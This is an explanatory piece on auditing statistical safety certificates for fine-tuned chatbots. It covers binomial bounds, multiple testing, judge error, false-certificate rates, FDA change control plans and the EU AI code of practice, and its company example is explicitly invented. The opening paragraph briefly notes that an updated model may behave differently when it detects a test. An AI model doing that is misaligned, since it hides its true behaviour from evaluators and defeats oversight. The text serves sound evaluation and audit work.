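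A failed campaign is also weak evidence of safety if the attackers would have failed against an unsafe model too. Kaur suggests measuring how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. About 4,400 answers on a fixed benchmark, all harmless, would favour a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by the same factor. If the procedure instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model. And if the updated model behaves differently when it detects a test, the success rate measured on the known unsafe model will overstate how informative the test is.

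## Judging a certificate that someone else issued

An auditor, regulator or customer often sees only one sentence and must decide how much to rely on it. Suppose a company fine-tunes its chatbot and publishes this claim: "Harmful answers at most 2%, 95% confidence, 1,000 prompts." The company's technical file lists 13 harmful answers in the 1,000 prompts and an upper limit of 1.9%.

The table lists seven questions for an auditor and the records needed to answer them. The last column shows the limit that this invented company's data still support after the auditor corrects the defects found up to that row.

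| Question | Records that answer it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and population does the claim cover? | Fingerprint of the released weights, system settings, sampling plan | 1.9% |
| What are N and β? | Prompt file with the source of each prompt | 2.3% |
| Which bound did the issuer use? | Score for each prompt, analysis script | 2.6% |
| What did the issuer fix before seeing the data? | Dated analysis plan, access log for the test set | 3.3% |
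| How many models and thresholds did it try? | Log of every evaluation run, including failures | 3.9% |
| Who scored the answers? | Judge's version and instructions, human-labelled sample | 6.5% |
| What would void the claim? | List of conditions, change log, traffic monitoring | 11.2% |

### The 2% certificate, question by question

The auditor first compares the fingerprints of the certified weights and the deployed model. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if any parameter changes. Here they match. If the certificate covered a box-shaped region of parameters, the file would also need to include the box's limits, and the auditor would check that the deployed parameters lie within them.

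The population is less clear, because "harmful answers at most 2%" could refer to all answers or only to answers to harmful requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, a chatbot that complies with every harmful request gives harmful answers to only 1% of all requests, so it meets a 2% limit on ordinary traffic. According to its sampling plan, the company tested only harmful requests, all in English. Its claim is therefore much stronger than one about ordinary traffic, but it doesn't extend to other languages.

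According to the prompt file, the company wrote 500 templates and made two prompts from each. Prompts from the same template are not independent, so the auditor keeps one of each pair, chosen at random without looking at the scores. Of the 500 remaining answers, 7 are harmful, and the company's formula now gives an upper bound of 2.3%. The auditor also checks whether the 95% confidence level applies to this claim alone or to several claims together.

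According to the analysis script, the company used the normal approximation, which is unreliable for rare failures. The exact binomial limit for 7 failures in 500 is 2.6%. Even with 1,000 independent prompts, the exact limit for 13 harmful answers would have been 2.06%, so the formula alone determined whether the chatbot passed. An auditor can repeat this calculation in a minute if the certificate includes the number of failures.

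The company's dated plan lists 510 templates. After scoring, an employee removed ten as "unclear". Some may have been unclear, but the plan contained no rule for removing them, and the employee could see the scores. The auditor puts the ten back, draws one prompt from each and finds 3 more harmful answers. That makes 10 harmful answers in 510, which puts the limit at 3.3%. Other certificates depend on other dates. For a certified region, the auditor needs to know when the issuer froze the box. For a certificate computed on the fine-tuning data, the base model should have been released before anyone collected and labelled the examples.

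According to the evaluation log, the company tested five versions on these prompts, all trained before the first test, and released the one with the fewest harmful answers. Dividing β among the five leaves 1% for each, which raises the limit to 3.9%. If the developers had used early results to build later versions, the auditor would need the larger correction for a reused test set. Each threshold also counts as a separate system, so a company that tries four thresholds for a safety filter on each of five versions has tested 20 systems.

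A language model judge scored all the answers. The company later had people check 300 answers that the judge had rated harmless, all from the released version and each to a prompt from a new template, and they found 2 harmful ones. The auditor adds an upper limit on the rate of flagged answers to one on the rate of missed harmful answers, giving each limit half of the 5% failure probability. Dividing the first half among the five versions gives a limit of 4.1% for flagged answers. The limit for missed answers is 2.4%, so the total is 6.5%.

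Human labels can also be uncertain. In their study of bio-creep, Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer that is judged against a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. Doctors may define the disease differently, and a test result may change what they look for. For a chatbot, the auditor can at least ask how often two people labeled the same answer differently.

The change log shows that the company has since opened the chatbot to users in other countries, and that 5% of harmful requests now arrive in languages the test didn't include. In the worst case, the chatbot fails on all of them, and the limit rises to 0.95 × 6.5% + 5% = 11.2%. Further fine-tuning would void the certificate, as would a new system prompt or filter if the company tested the chatbot with the old one.

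The judge flagged about 2% of the answers in the auditor's sample, and people found harm in 0.7% of the answers they checked, so a rough estimate for English requests is 2.6%. The true rate could still be below 2%, so the auditor should report that the company hasn't established its claim, not that the claim is false or that the chatbot is unsafe.

### Why 95% is not the chance that this certificate is true

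Now suppose that every issuer follows the procedure correctly. A regulator receives 100 models, 90 of them unsafe, and tests each with β = 5%. On average, up to 4.5 of the unsafe models pass by chance. If 6 of the 10 safe models also pass, the regulator issues about 10.5 certificates, of which 4.5, or 43%, are false. If only 20 of the 100 models are unsafe and the pass rates are the same, 1 unsafe model and 48 safe ones pass, so only about 2% of the certificates are false.

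The test is the same in both cases, and so is the "95% confidence" on each certificate. If u is the share of submitted models that are unsafe and w is the share of safe models that pass, the share of false certificates is at most

uβ/(uβ + (1 − u)w)

The maximum applies only if all the unsafe models are just over the limit. With 1,000 independent prompts and a 2% limit, a model with a true rate of 4% would almost never pass. So when the procedure is sound, most false certificates go to models that exceed the limit only slightly.

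A smaller β reduces the share of false certificates, but it makes safe models less likely to pass unless the test uses more data. With β = 1% and enough prompts that 6 of the 10 safe models still pass, the share in the first case falls from 43% to 13%.

One certificate isn't enough to calculate this share, because it depends on the other models that developers submit. A regulator who sees all the results can estimate it. Suppose power calculations show that safe models pass 60% of the time, but only 10 or 11 of 100 submissions pass. Then about 90 of the submissions must have been unsafe, and a passing result deserves much less trust than it would if most submissions passed.

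### Failed attempts that nobody reports

That estimate requires a record of the failures, which issuers have little reason to publish. Suppose a company keeps testing an unsafe chatbot, each time with 1,000 fresh prompts, until it passes. Each test has at most a 5% chance of a false pass. If the chatbot is just over the limit, the chance that it passes at least one of 14 tests is about 51%. The company then publishes only the test it passed, and the plan, prompts, scores and script for that test could all be in order.

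Failed tests are also evidence about the model. If three tests of the same version found 25, 22 and 27 harmful answers per 1,000 and a fourth found 12, the fourth, taken alone, would support a 2% limit. But the four tests together found 86 harmful answers in 4,000, or 2.15%, which is above the limit.

Issuers can show how many tests they ran by registering each one with an outside party beforehand. Alternatively, the outside party can hold the prompts and count how often the issuer asks for a result. An auditor who learns of k earlier attempts, each with a 5% failure probability, should treat the overall failure probability as up to (k + 1) × 5%. If the number of attempts is unknown, the 95% confidence level has no clear meaning.

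### Predetermined change control plans

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can instead describe such changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. It can then make the planned updates without a new submission for each one.

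FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. A plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the methods should include acceptance criteria defined in advance, and that the guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. But US law lets FDA require performance standards for changes made under a plan.

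The December 2024 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), since replaced by the current edition, recommended that manufacturers specify a statistical test for each change and keep the test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. If a change failed its criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out.

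In an appendix, FDA asked how the manufacturer would determine the sample size and how it would stop developers from learning too much about reused test data. It also asked whether errors in the reference standard, such as a doctor's wrong diagnosis, were independent of the device's errors. An auditor would ask much the same questions about the chatbot. But FDA did not prescribe a minimum sample size, a confidence level, a type of bound or a limit on the total error over a series of updates.

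One of FDA's hypothetical examples shows why the sample size matters. A manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. FDA didn't specify figures, so suppose the original monitor detects 90% of emergencies, the margin is five points and β is 5%. With 100 emergencies in the test, the manufacturer can show a sensitivity above 85% only if the new monitor misses at most 8. A monitor whose sensitivity is still exactly 90% would pass only 32% of the time. N here is the number of emergencies, even if the test also includes thousands of stable patients.

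FDA also recommended comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This limits bio-creep, but a device can still lose earlier gains. Suppose its accuracy rises ten points above the original's and each comparison permits a five-point loss. Three later updates could each lower accuracy by four points, leaving the device two points below the original without exceeding either limit.

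If an investigation traced a failed test to a cause unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer could test again, which is reasonable if, for example, someone loaded the wrong files. But two independent tests at 5% each give a bad update up to a 9.75% chance of passing at least one, so an auditor should ask for both results and the investigation. FDA was stricter about departures from the plan. In another of its examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the change itself.

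Regulators in other countries are considering similar plans. In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) calls for acceptance criteria to be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". The document sets no legal requirements, and some countries may not accept such plans. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before they are sold and how to monitor them afterwards.

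### Updated models under the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to comply with them. The code is voluntary, as the research centre CSET points out. One of its chapters covers safety and security.

Developers who sign the code fully assess a model's systemic risks (large-scale harms) before they put it on the market. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that they also run lighter evaluations at certain trigger points throughout the model's life. They repeat the full assessment before they update the Model Report, which documents the model's risks and safeguards. An update that doesn't lead to a new Model Report may therefore get only the lighter evaluations.

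Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, judging by benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture. Developers usually have this information only about their own models, so an updated version of a compliant model is an obvious candidate for the second exception.

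Having the same architecture as the original is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is similarly safe. The Llama versions that began to answer a third or more of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning had the same basic architecture as the original. Benchmark results are more informative if the benchmarks include harmful requests, but a comparison needs a margin and a sample size, and the code gives no figure for either. The code also doesn't prescribe a confidence level or a type of bound for the full risk assessment.

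The code's rules on records are more useful to an auditor. Signatories have to keep detailed records of their safety and risk management work for at least ten years, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They publish summaries only where this is needed to reduce risks, and a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" can be exempt. The logs behind a claim may therefore exist even if no customer has seen them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers developers a template based on the code. An auditor could reasonably look for sample sizes and margins in the template's sections on similarly safe models, rigorous evaluations and report updates.

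### A weak bound or a bare score

One view is that even a weak bound is better than an unqualified score. If the company had published only "1.3% harmful answers", a reader could not have told whether this meant 13 in 1,000 or 1 in 77. The exact limits are 2.1% for the first and 6.0% for the second. A stated bound also commits the issuer to a claim that others can check and cite in a contract. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could write a certified region into its terms of use for customers who fine-tune the model.

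The opposing view is that people trust a formal label more than its assumptions justify. Readers remember "2%" and "95%" and forget that the test used only English prompts and an imperfect judge. In the invented example, correcting the statistics raised the limit from 1.9% to 3.9%. Correcting for the judge and the new languages, neither of which appears in the company's formula, raised it to 11.2%. If buyers or regulators start to require certificates, developers will also have a stronger reason to keep testing until they get one.

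Which view is right depends largely on whether the reader can get the records. A regulator who can demand the logs learns far more from a certificate than from a bare score, because the certificate contains a specific claim to recalculate. A customer who sees only the published sentence can't tell whether the data support 1.9% or 6.5%. That customer may learn little more from the certificate than from a bare score, but will find it considerably more persuasive.
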